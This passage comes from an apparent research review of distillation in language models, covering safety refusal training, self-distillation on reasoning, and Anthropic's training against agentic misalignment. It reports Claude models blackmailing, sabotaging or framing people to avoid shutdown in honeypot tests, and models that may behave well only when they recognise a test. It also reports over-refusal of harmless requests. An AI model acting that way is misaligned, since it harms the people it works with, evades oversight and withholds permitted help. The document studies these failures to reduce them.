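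The student trained on roughly 40,000 harmful political requests and no harmless ones. Its refusal rate on such harmful requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but its false refusal rate on XSTest, which is mostly not about politics, also rose, from 2% to 74%. The training refusals came from a prompted copy of the student, which did not prevent it from learning to refuse harmless requests.

In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests to the training data, paired with answers the model wrote without the instruction. False refusals on new harmless political requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, so the improvement may be smaller on requests from other sources. The results for written refusals show the same pattern,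 with fewer false refusals and a moderate loss of safety.

The source of the harmless answers also seems to matter. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from another model with the student's own, and XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. The new answers had also passed a check that the old ones had not, so either change could have caused the drop.

They also found a coverage problem specific to prompted teachers. On the first attempt, the instruction failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.88% of the harmful requests. Discarding these requests would remove the ones on which the teacher is least reliable, and nobody could tell from the remaining data. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failure rate to 0.20%.

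In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same recipe on general safety data and included harmless requests from the start, which the model answered without the refusal instruction. On Qwen3-8B, false refusals on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%, while harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 35% to 9%. Training on ready-made refusals with a fixed line of reasoning led to 37.6% false refusals. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the false refusal rate was 6.4% with ThinkSafe and 83.6% with the ready-made refusals. Lee and colleagues note that the methods differ in their data and objectives, so the gap does not measure the benefit of self-written refusals alone.

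A student can avoid its teacher's false refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) changed a teacher's activations so strongly that the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student distilled from it did not refuse them excessively. These instructions are ordinary requests with few threatening words, so they would expose a student that refuses everything but miss most refusals triggered by particular words.

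The effect of a refusal's form still needs a direct test in context distillation. A prompted teacher may vary its openings more than a dataset of stock refusals does, or it may begin every refusal with the same apology. Kim and Kim found the same ranking when they put example refusals in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, which suggests that the form of the examples in a teacher's prompt can affect its false refusals. It is unknown whether a student inherits the improvement. An experiment could distill two teachers on the same requests, where one teacher starts its refusals with a stock apology and the other starts by naming the requested act. It could then compare each student with its own teacher on harmless requests that share vocabulary with the harmful ones.

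Training on the teacher's token probabilities could also change the size of these effects. The written refusals in these studies treat every harmful request as certain to be refused. Token probabilities would also include the teacher's uncertainty, for example when it had a 60% chance of refusing and a 40% chance of answering. That extra information might weaken a topic-based shortcut, but only for requests in the distillation inputs.

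## Teachers shown the solution: students that copy the confidence without the knowledge

In the earlier cases, the prompts mostly told the teacher how to behave. Apart from details such as Llama 2's category templates, they contained nothing about the individual request. Researchers who train models to reason often include each problem's solution in the teacher's prompt and leave it out of the student's. Because the teacher and student are copies of the same model, the solution is meant to make the teacher worth imitating.

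*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced a widely used version, on-policy self-distillation. Its premise is that a capable model can make sense of a worked solution and so teach a copy of itself that sees only the problem. As in other on-policy methods, the student writes an attempt and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities along it. As *One Symptom, Three Levers* explains, the teacher writes nothing. It sees the problem, the solution and the student's attempt.

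A related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), gives the teacher a successful attempt at the same problem, or feedback such as an error message from running the student's code. Neither method needs a larger model, and both provide a training signal at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt.

### What the solution does to the teacher's reasoning

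Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, first examined how a solution in the prompt changes what a model writes. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answer 100 mathematics problems under four conditions, using problems that it solved in an eighth to a half of its attempts. They counted how often it used ten words that usually express doubt, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

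| Contents of the prompt | Correct (%) | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and the solution's final write-up | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and an answer the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Problem and full solution, including its long reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers would contain fewer of these words, but the rate per thousand tokens also fell, from about 14 without the solution to about 5 with the full solution.

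The write-up alone raised accuracy from 30% to 78% but barely reduced length or doubt. The model wrote confidently when it had a full line of reasoning to follow, and the result alone was apparently not enough.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers written without the solution, and separately on 800 correct answers written with it. The second version is context distillation on finished answers, with a different prompt for each problem. These are the scores on four sets of competition and textbook problems, in percent:

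| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Fine-tuned on answers written without the solution | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Fine-tuned on answers written with the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

An AIME test has only thirty questions, so each is worth more than three points and the small changes in the middle row mean little. The losses in the last row are far larger and appear on every test.

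Every training answer was correct, so wrong answers from the teacher can't explain the result. But the teacher had seen the solution when it wrote them, which made them poor examples for a model that hadn't. They were also shorter, at about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000. The student may have learned to stop early, and this experiment can't separate the effects of brevity and confidence.

### Training on the student's own attempts

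The problem persisted when the student wrote the attempts and the teacher only scored them. Kim and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards attempts with the right final answer. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. SDPO lowered it by about 40% when the teacher's prompt contained the full solution, and by less when it contained only the write-up. A small Qwen model lost about 46% and a larger one about 12%, both in *thinking mode*, where the model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

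In one of their examples, the task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits. The rows, read as three-digit numbers, must add up to 999, and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, must add up to 99. The self-distilled model correctly worked out that the digits in each column add up to 9 and that those in the top row add up to 8. Then it counted ten possibilities for each column, left out the condition on the top row and answered 1,000. It checked this only against the sample grid in the problem, which satisfies all the conditions and so couldn't reveal the mistake. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept the condition, rechecked its work several times and found the correct answer, 45.

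The training signal was strongest on words that express doubt, where the divergence between teacher and student was about 2 to 7 times the average over frequent tokens. GPT-5.4 counted about 9 expressions of uncertainty per answer from the self-distilled model, compared with 21 from the original.

Kim and colleagues tested whether losing these words is harmful in itself by penalizing them directly during reinforcement learning. GRPO normally raises the probability of every token in an attempt that did better than the others on the same problem. They changed it to lower the probability of the ten uncertainty words, even in correct attempts. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO.

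This is the paper's best evidence that the loss of doubt contributes to the decline. The penalty may have removed the model's habit of verifying its work along with the words "check" and "wait", since those words often introduce an actual check.

Zhang and colleagues found that every kind of reference material they tested lowered the probability of words expressing doubt, both in the set-up where students improved and in the one where they got worse. Relaxing the loss at those words hardly changed how often students used them. A teacher that discourages doubt therefore doesn't always produce a worse student, and the effect seems to depend on which attempts the teacher scores.

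Asking the teacher to sound less certain did not fix the problem. Kim and colleagues told the teacher to reason from scratch in full detail and to include as much uncertainty as possible. It then used 31.4 uncertainty words per answer, up from 8.8 but far below the 182.5 it used without the solution. Students trained with this prompt did slightly better than before but still lost much of their accuracy.

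### The average of many informed teachers

The averaging result from Hossain and colleagues helps explain why the confidence carries over when the knowledge does not. Its proof takes only a few lines. As before, $z$ is what the student sees and $R$ is the hidden information, here the solution. Let $\bar p$ be the teacher's average over the solutions that could go with $z$. Write $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ for entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a single solution, the divergence is

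$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta)=-H(p_T)-\sum_y p_T(y\mid z,R)\log p_\theta(y\mid z).$$

The student's term $\log p_\theta(y\mid z)$ does not depend on $R$. Averaging the last sum over $R$ therefore just replaces $p_T$ with $\bar p$, and that sum equals $H(\bar p)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_\theta)$. Altogether, the expected loss is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\big[H(p_T(\cdot\mid z,R))\big]}_{\text{the student cannot change this}}+\;\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

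The last term is zero when the student equals the average. The rest is the mutual information that no amount of training removes.

Suppose a student has reached a point in a problem where the answer could be A or B. In 60% of the cases that look like this to the student, the answer is A. The teacher knows which case it is. With invented numbers, the probabilities of the next token might be:

| Next token | Teacher, solution is A | Teacher, solution is B | Best student |
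|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 94% | 4% | 58% |
| "B" | 4% | 94% | 40% |
| "wait" | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The student's chance of writing "A" is $0.6\times 94\%+0.4\times 4\%=58\%$. A loss of about 0.50 nats remains. But the teacher almost never writes "wait" in either case, so the student can copy this part of the behavior perfectly.

Now suppose that the original model wrote "A" 36% of the time, "B" 24% and "wait" 40%, and that after "wait" it checked its work and got the answer right 80% of the time. Overall, it was right about 63% of the time. The best student is right only about 52% of the time, so training has fully met its objective but made the model less accurate.

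The student in the example splits its probability between A and B, so it isn't confident in a statistical sense. It is more uncertain than the teacher but less uncertain than the original model. Its text doesn't show this uncertainty, because it picks one answer and continues. Kim and colleagues found the same order in average entropy per token, which was about 0.38 in the original DeepSeek model, 0.25 after SDPO and 0.22 when the original model wrote with the solution in view, although these averages come from different texts.

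The kind of average the student learns depends on the loss. If the arguments of the divergence are swapped, the ideal student's distribution is proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, $\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}[\log p_T(y\mid z,R)]\big)$. In the example, that gives 62% for "A", 33% for "B" and 5% for "wait", so hesitation is still rare.

### From an information gap to a shortcut

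A student that takes a shortcut could have matched the teacher by following the intended rule, but when the teacher has information the student lacks, no rule based on the student's input would be enough. Mathematics is a borderline case because a problem determines its answer, so a strong enough student could work it out. The information gap therefore depends on what the student can compute. Hossain and colleagues found that it shrinks in larger models. In their recovery test, the advantage of having the solution fell from 40 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 17 in a 4-billion-parameter one.

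The two problems can still occur together, as with the delivery dates in the shop example. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *DOPD* that students may learn shortcuts tied to the hidden information because these are easier to fit than the teacher's real ability. In their experiments, giving hints only to the teacher produced a small early advantage over ordinary distillation, followed by a decline.

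In a small training set, the easiest cue to learn is which problem has been given. Each problem has a fixed answer, so a student that has memorized the answers can match the confident teacher without solving anything. This even closes the information gap between them on the training problems, because a student that recognizes the problem can recall the solution the teacher was shown. On a new problem, the student is still confident but has no memorized answer.

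Students also pick up wording that makes sense only with the hidden prompt. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, trained models cited a "reference solution" that was not in their input, and did so more often as training progressed over 100 steps. Their divergence from the teacher dropped briefly and then stayed close to its starting level, as would be expected if most of it could not be removed. *DAPD* describes students that state an unsupported answer and build a derivation as if they already knew the answer. This behavior also developed during training.

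The averaging result probably explains these leaks. Averaging removes the content of the solutions, but it can preserve remarks that refer to a solution, as it preserves the confident tone, because every teacher prompt contains one.

### More problems, the same informed teacher

Self-distillation raises accuracy on some tasks and lowers it on others. SDPO shortened answers on both chemistry questions and competition mathematics, but accuracy improved faster than with reinforcement learning on chemistry and fell on mathematics. Kim and colleagues propose that the range of problems covered explains the difference. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions come from the same types. A coding benchmark where SDPO had also done well used the same 131 problems for training and testing. In mathematics, the model trained on about 14,000 different problems and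 was tested on problems from other sources.

They tested the idea by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, shortening the answers further began to hold back the training score, and reinforcement learning did better. Its answers grew longer as problems were added.

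On AIME 2024 and MATH500, which were not part of the training data, training on more problems increased the gains from reinforcement learning and reduced the losses from SDPO. Even with the full dataset, SDPO left the model below its starting point. SDPO removed the most uncertainty words when it trained on the fewest problems, while reinforcement learning tended to add more of them as the dataset grew.

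With SDPO, training scores rose fastest on the small problem sets, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Memorization would produce this pattern, because a student trained on a few dozen problems can learn the answers and drop the reasoning it would need for others. Larger sets are harder to memorize, which may be why they reduced the damage.

Broader coverage helped less here than in the task-number experiment. A plausible reason is that adding mathematics problems, unlike mixing the tasks and numbers, doesn't add examples that distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule. Each new problem comes with its own solution, so the teacher is confident on that one too, and both "write confidently" and "write confidently when the solution is known" fit every training example. To tell these rules apart, the student would need examples of a teacher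 that lacks the solution and hesitates.

The runs with few problems also repeated each problem more often, so repetition may account for some of the damage. The contrast between chemistry and mathematics may also reflect differences in subject and difficulty as well as coverage.

### Gains that disappear on new problems

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, returned to the coding benchmark and removed the overlap between training and test problems. The original evaluation of SDPO had held back half of each problem's test cases but used the same problems. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two halves, trained on one and tested on both. These are the changes in percentage points after 200 training steps, averaged over four runs:

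| Model | SDPO, trained problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | Reinforcement learning, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

This weakness showed up on new problems but not on new test cases for the old ones, because a program that passes one set of tests for a problem usually passes another. Adhinarta and colleagues also reproduced the earlier result in favor of SDPO, which after 80 steps beat reinforcement learning on the problems it had trained on. With longer training, reinforcement learning overtook SDPO on those problems too in both Qwen models. SDPO's solutions also became less varied, another sign of memorization.

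They trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on four sciences and on tool use, which means writing correct calls to software tools. Training on chemistry with SDPO raised the chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for reinforcement learning. But it lowered physics from 59.2% to 46.6%, whereas reinforcement learning left physics at 60.3%. Across the four sciences, SDPO reduced average accuracy outside the trained subject by 7 to 17 points. The exception was training on tool use, which raised average accuracy outside the domain by about 1 point.

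The chemistry student's shorter answers therefore came with a drop in performance on questions outside the chemistry test. This supports Kim and colleagues' view that a narrow test can miss the harm from losing uncertainty, though Adhinarta and colleagues did not measure whether lost uncertainty caused the drop.

### How much the solution contributes

Many positive results for on-policy self-distillation come from experiments in which the teacher and student differ in another way. The teacher scores the attempt with thinking mode on, while the student writes it with thinking mode off. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two differences separately. The table shows the percentage of competition problems that Qwen3-8B students answered correctly with thinking mode off. The original model scored 19.3%.

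| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher with thinking mode off |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| One for a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

The gains came from the teacher's thinking mode. Showing the teacher the right solution added nothing, and leaving it out worked best. The students had learned to reason at length even with thinking mode off. In some configurations, most of their answers even contained an end-of-reasoning marker with no matching start marker.

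Other researchers got similar results with different controls. *Dissecting On-Policy Self-Distillation* replaced the solution with a different problem and its solution, and the student still improved. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared giving the teacher correct answers with giving it deliberately wrong ones, and found that the correct answers were not consistently better. Zhang and colleagues found that a small Qwen model gained 1.8 points on held-out problems when the teacher's prompt contained no solution, 1.7 when it contained another problem's answer, and 3.1 when it contained a polished solution. The polished solution's advantage was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several kinds of reference.

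These findings seem to conflict with Hossain and colleagues' recovery test, in which the right solution helped a great deal, but the teacher did the writing in that test. In training, the teacher only scores the student's tokens, and those scores depend mostly on things other than the solution's content. Hossain and colleagues traced 55% of the divergence between teacher and student to the thinking-mode format, 15% to the instructions and layout around the solution, and 30% to the solution's content. In a model more than twice as large, the content's share was only 17%. The format and layout are the same for every problem, so a student can learn their effect.

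This helps explain both the gains and the losses. When the teacher uses thinking mode and the student doesn't, the student mostly learns to reason at greater length, which helps. When both use it, that difference is gone, and the teacher's access to the solution has more influence on what the student learns. In a small Qwen model, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy rose and later fell when only the teacher used thinking mode, but fell throughout when both did.

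Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that self-distillation lowered the accuracy of five thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms, and that the loss grew with the amount of information withheld from the student. Distillation from a separate teacher improved thinking models, but adding privileged information to that teacher's prompt reversed the gains, so the harm does not come from self-distillation as such.

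One remedy is to train only where the teacher's advantage is small. Hossain and colleagues found that about 70% of student attempts in standard training never reached a correct answer, and that the teacher relies most on the solution in these failed attempts. When they cut off attempts that had ended correctly, the student could continue from that point with 95% success, compared with 99% for the teacher. So they sampled eight attempts per problem and trained only on the shortest correct one. They also replaced the written solution in the teacher's prompt with another of the student's attempts, usually one that hadn't reached the right answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the standard method by about three points, but the training required generating more attempts.

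### Prompts that hold for every input

When the system prompt is constant, the student doesn't have to average over different prompts, as it does when the prompt changes with each problem. In *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation failed on mathematics when each prompt contained the answer to its problem, but succeeded when the prompt expressed a rule common to all inputs, such as a system prompt or a style preference. The models internalized a fixed prompt without losing accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also report that, on two benchmarks of character and emotional style, self-distillation learned faster than two reinforcement learning methods that sampled the same number of answers.

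They limit the negative finding to the settings they tested. Facts about a single input can still help a student that can recover them. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained a small model to write advice for a larger agent whose weights stayed fixed. The teacher had the correct outcomes of past tasks, while the small model had only the task.

In a simulated web shop, useful advice included the exact size and color buttons to click. These differ from task to task, but the customer's instruction mentions them, so the small model could learn to copy them. Its advice raised the agent's success rate from 3.8% to 23.2%. The advice helped little with choosing the right tables in a database, a harder task where the small model had to make the same inference that the agent kept getting wrong.

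*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested self-distillation in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. The student reached 87.9% success when the teacher's prompt contained a record of how to complete the same task, 34.8% when the record came from a different task, and only 5.4%, lower than before training, when the material came from another domain. Unlike in the mathematics experiments, the content of the prompt clearly mattered. One possible reason is that an agent that doesn't know where an object is can go and look, so the student can learn a search routine from a teacher that already knew the location.

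*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) also studied agents, but it changed how the teacher was trained instead of restricting what the teacher saw. The teacher's prompt included a hint drawn from a stronger model's actions on the same task, given in full, as tool names only, or as a short summary. The same network served as both teacher and student. Training rewarded the teacher for completing the task and penalized it for moving too far from what the student would do without the hint. The penalty discourages behavior that only makes sense with the hint.

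On new customer service and travel planning tasks, this worked better than the usual approach of fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers and reasoning, then applying reinforcement learning. Training the teacher first and distilling it afterwards gave worse results in early experiments. The method needs a reward for completing the task, and developers distilling a general instruction about tone or caution often don't have one.

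## Anthropic's ethical dilemmas: good behavior on trained scenarios and little change elsewhere

In tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later distilled fixed instructions about ethics and human oversight into student models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the training and its results. Students trained on near copies of the tests learned to pass them but did no better in broader audits. Students trained on advice conversations did as well on the tests and better in the audits, with a training set 28 times smaller than the largest set of near copies.

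### Honeypots

In each test, the model acts as an autonomous agent with a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to advance it, which is why Anthropic calls the tests *honeypots*. In the blackmail scenario, the agent reads a company's emails and learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair. In the other two, it can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame someone for serious crimes. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. Claude Sonnet 4, the model used in most of the experiments, took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over the three scenarios.

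Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the safety training data. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of that data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They suggest that a model in an unfamiliar agentic scenario falls back on what it learned in pretraining and continues the prompt as if it were a dramatic story about an AI.

One of their experiments supports this. In a version of the sabotage test set in cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage is acceptable, so some of the model's good behavior depended on a surface cue before the new training began.

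### Training on near copies of the test

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the honeypots. They sampled the model's answers, used another model to remove the unethical ones, and fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. Although every transcript showed the right decision in a very similar situation, the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

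They then tried context distillation, adding an instruction to the system prompt, sampling and filtering answers as before, and removing the instruction before training. Some instructions covered a single theme, such as honesty, transparency or deference to human decisions. The most effective instruction combined these themes, telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on the resulting answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. The results were similar when every dataset contained 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference between the instructions.

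The model declines the unethical option in both sets of answers, so Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning. In one answer written without the instruction, an agent that inspects fishing vessels refuses to sabotage a rival system, but mostly discusses vessel safety and its assigned goals. In an answer written with the instruction, an agent facing an unfair performance comparison explains its objections to falsifying records, then decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

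The loss suggests a related explanation. Suppose the model already declines with probability $g$ in some scenario. Keeping only its good answers divides their probabilities by $g$ and sets all others to zero. The divergence of the original model $p$ from this target is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}}\frac{p(y\mid x)}{g}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)/g}{p(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{1}{g}.$$

If $g$ is 0.78, as the 22% rate on the tests would imply, this comes to 0.25 nats for the whole answer. The model could have written nearly all of the answer anyway, so training on it changes little. An added instruction alters answers throughout, which gives the student more to learn. The 0.78 is only an illustration, because Kutasov and colleagues don't report how often the model declined in the training scenarios.

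### Little improvement in broader audits

Anthropic also runs an automated alignment assessment, in which an auditing model tests the target model in many simulated situations and scores its behavior. Training on the near copies did not improve the target model's scores on this assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without much reducing it.

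The released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on these scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports two deceptive actions in about 52,000 prompts from the honeypot tests. But in scenarios very different from the training ones, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models. The system card also reports large improvements over earlier models on every audit measure of harmful autonomous action, so its behavior did improve more broadly. The models differ in many other parts of their training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

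The near copies would fit a shortcut such as "behave well in scenes that look like a test". Sonnet 4.5 speculated significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. Similar remarks appeared during training, mostly in environments about high-stakes agentic behavior. Anthropic withheld its full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5 because that model also often recognized the tests, according to a system card passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. This doesn't prove that either model behaved well because it recognized a test, since a model can notice that a scenario looks artificial and still decline for ethical reasons.

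Kutasov and colleagues do not report how the prompted teacher, Sonnet 4 with the combined instruction in its system prompt, performs in the same audits. Without those results, it is hard to tell whether the student learned a shortcut or the instruction was inadequate even when it was in the prompt. The student's audit scores did not improve, which suggests that it reverted to the original model's behavior, but an average score can hide changes in opposite directions.

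The account also omits the prompted model's misalignment rate on the honeypots, so readers can't tell whether the student's remaining 3% comes from imperfect imitation or whether the teacher would do equally badly before filtering.

### Dilemmas that belong to the user

The researchers then built the *difficult advice* training set, which looks much less like the test. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the model what to do. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses affect more of the network without human approval, because recent attacks moved faster than the analysts. The model declines to name a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests automating reversible measures while keeping human approval for those that could interrupt service.

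To make the set, the team divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave, into sections. Sonnet 4 wrote a dilemma for a section and revised it to sound more realistic. It then drafted an answer with an added instruction to follow the constitution, and rewrote that answer after being shown the relevant section. The team chose Sonnet 4 because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to misaligned behavior.

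The honeypot results are below. The figures for the complete advice set come from Kutasov and colleagues' comparisons with the other sets.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|
| None of these sets | 22 |
| Near copies, filtered answers without an added instruction | 15 |
| Near copies, best added instruction, about 29 million tokens | 3 |
| Near copies, added instruction, about 85 million tokens | 1 |
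| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | 1 |
| Difficult advice without revised dilemmas | 2 |
| Difficult advice without rewritten answers | 19 |

The advice set matched the best result from the near copies with 1/28 of the data. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of the automated assessment, ahead of the models trained on either size of the near-copy set.

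This transfer is surprising because the training conversations ask the model for advice, while the tests let it act. In one blackmail transcript, the trained model considers five options, rejects using the affair to coerce anyone, and accepts the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it. Before training, models that chose blackmail often acknowledged that blackmail was ethically doubtful and then argued that their goal justified it.

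Much of the improvement depended on the rewriting step. Without it, training lowered the rate only three points from Sonnet 4's starting rate, to the 19% in the last row. That training set still contained a prompted teacher's answers to realistic dilemmas, so this was a fairly ordinary case of context distillation. The successful version is also a form of context distillation, since the rewriter saw a section of the constitution, but it gave the teacher a second attempt, with a more specific prompt and a draft to improve.

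The rewriter's prompt varied with the dilemma, which could have created an information gap. The gap probably wasn't serious, because the constitution states general principles and the user's message contains the facts they apply to. A student can learn which considerations matter in a dilemma about oversight without seeing the constitution's passage on oversight.

### A shortcut in another advice set

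In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026), Google DeepMind tried a similar procedure on Gemini 3 Flash. The teacher was the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a system prompt containing the trait it should show. The researchers removed this prompt and fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers. They then tested the student in four kinds of situation that differed from the training data, including long conversations with a delusional client and agentic tasks with tools. Its behavior improved in all four, though sometimes only mildly.

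An early version of the training data also produced a shortcut. To teach "appropriate agency", the researchers included examples in which the model asks for clarification when a question is underspecified. The student learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?".

Each example was reasonable by itself, so checking the answers one by one would not have revealed the problem. The dataset had too few questions that the teacher should simply answer. Google DeepMind describes the general pattern as "if X then Y" data teaching a model to always do Y. Adding ordinary conversations helped, as did a program that searches the whole dataset for patterns that recur too often.

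With this program, the researchers found that more than 20% of the answers opened by validating the user's feelings. They suspected that this habit made the student more willing to endorse delusions. Retraining without those answers reduced such openings from 26% to 20% but did not reduce the endorsement of delusions. The student had therefore picked up a habit that the delusion test did not detect.

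Google DeepMind also found that students trained without tool calls sometimes became worse at using tools. In an agentic test, this can look like better behavior, because a model might not blackmail anyone simply because it is unable to send the email. This is why it helps to check a student's competence before concluding that it showed restraint. Incompetence is a less likely explanation for Anthropic's advice-trained model, at least in the blackmail run, because the transcript shows that the model had read the emails and understood its options.

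### Inputs, reasoning and principles

The advice set may have done better in the audits because its inputs covered a wider range, or because its answers contained better reasoning or taught the student more of the constitution's principles. Anthropic's experiments only partly separate these explanations.

Better answers lowered the rate on the honeypots even when the kind of input stayed the same. Adding an instruction lowered it from 15% to 3% for the near copies, and rewriting lowered it from 19% to about 1% for the advice set. Rewriting may have both improved the reasoning and brought in more of the constitution's principles, so this result does not show which mattered more.

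The evidence from the audits is less clear, because the comparison is between near copies and advice conversations, which differ both in their inputs and in how the teacher produced its answers. Kutasov and colleagues could separate the two factors by rewriting the near-copy answers with the constitution in view as well. If a student trained on the rewritten answers did much better in the audits, the answers would be responsible. If only students trained on advice improved, the inputs would matter more. Audit results for the advice set without rewriting would also help, since the reported results for that version cover only the honeypots.

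Training on a narrow set of inputs can improve a model's behavior on others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on answers aligned with a constitution made a model safer even in categories that the researchers had removed from the training data. It also reports that the training approach that works best on inputs similar to the training data may not work best on inputs that differ more from it.

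Anthropic's most direct test of input range used reinforcement learning. Its older safety environments mostly contained a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied, complex system prompts but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present. When training included some of the modified environments, the model's honeypot results improved faster, by a small but statistically significant amount.

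A plausible reason is that the model had practiced refusing only in plain chats, so the absence of tools could be a cue for safe behavior. Adding irrelevant tools breaks that association the same way mixing the inputs did in the task-number experiment. The system prompts changed along with the tools, so the experiment does not show how much the tools contributed.

To teach the principles more directly, the team trained models on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AIs that follow it. A large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they contained no demonstrations in chat format and did not target the test scenarios. This supports the idea that knowing the principles helps, but many of the stories also narrate a character's reasons for acting well. Google DeepMind's first models trained on such documents became better at listing the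 desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, which suggests that knowledge is not enough by itself.

### The same fine-tuning, different rules

Two models can generalize differently from the same examples, so coverage can't be the only thing that determines which rule a model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by changing what the models read during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, like Claude's constitution.

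Li and colleagues gave two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model documents with different explanations for the same tastes in cheese. In one set, the model prefers products such as cream cheese because they are affordable, and in the other because they are American. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant states these preferences. The first copy came to prefer affordable options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

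The conversations were consistent with either value, and also with just a taste for certain cheeses. The documents influenced which of these the model adopted, rather like the extra input in the curve-fitting example.

Li and colleagues found a larger effect on tests of agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec explaining why a model shouldn't protect itself or its goals by harmful means, then fine-tuned on short conversations without tool use.

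| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Qwen3 reached almost the same near-zero rate without the documents when fine-tuned on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning. Enough demonstrations of good reasoning can therefore replace the documents on this test, though the test may be too easy to show a remaining difference.

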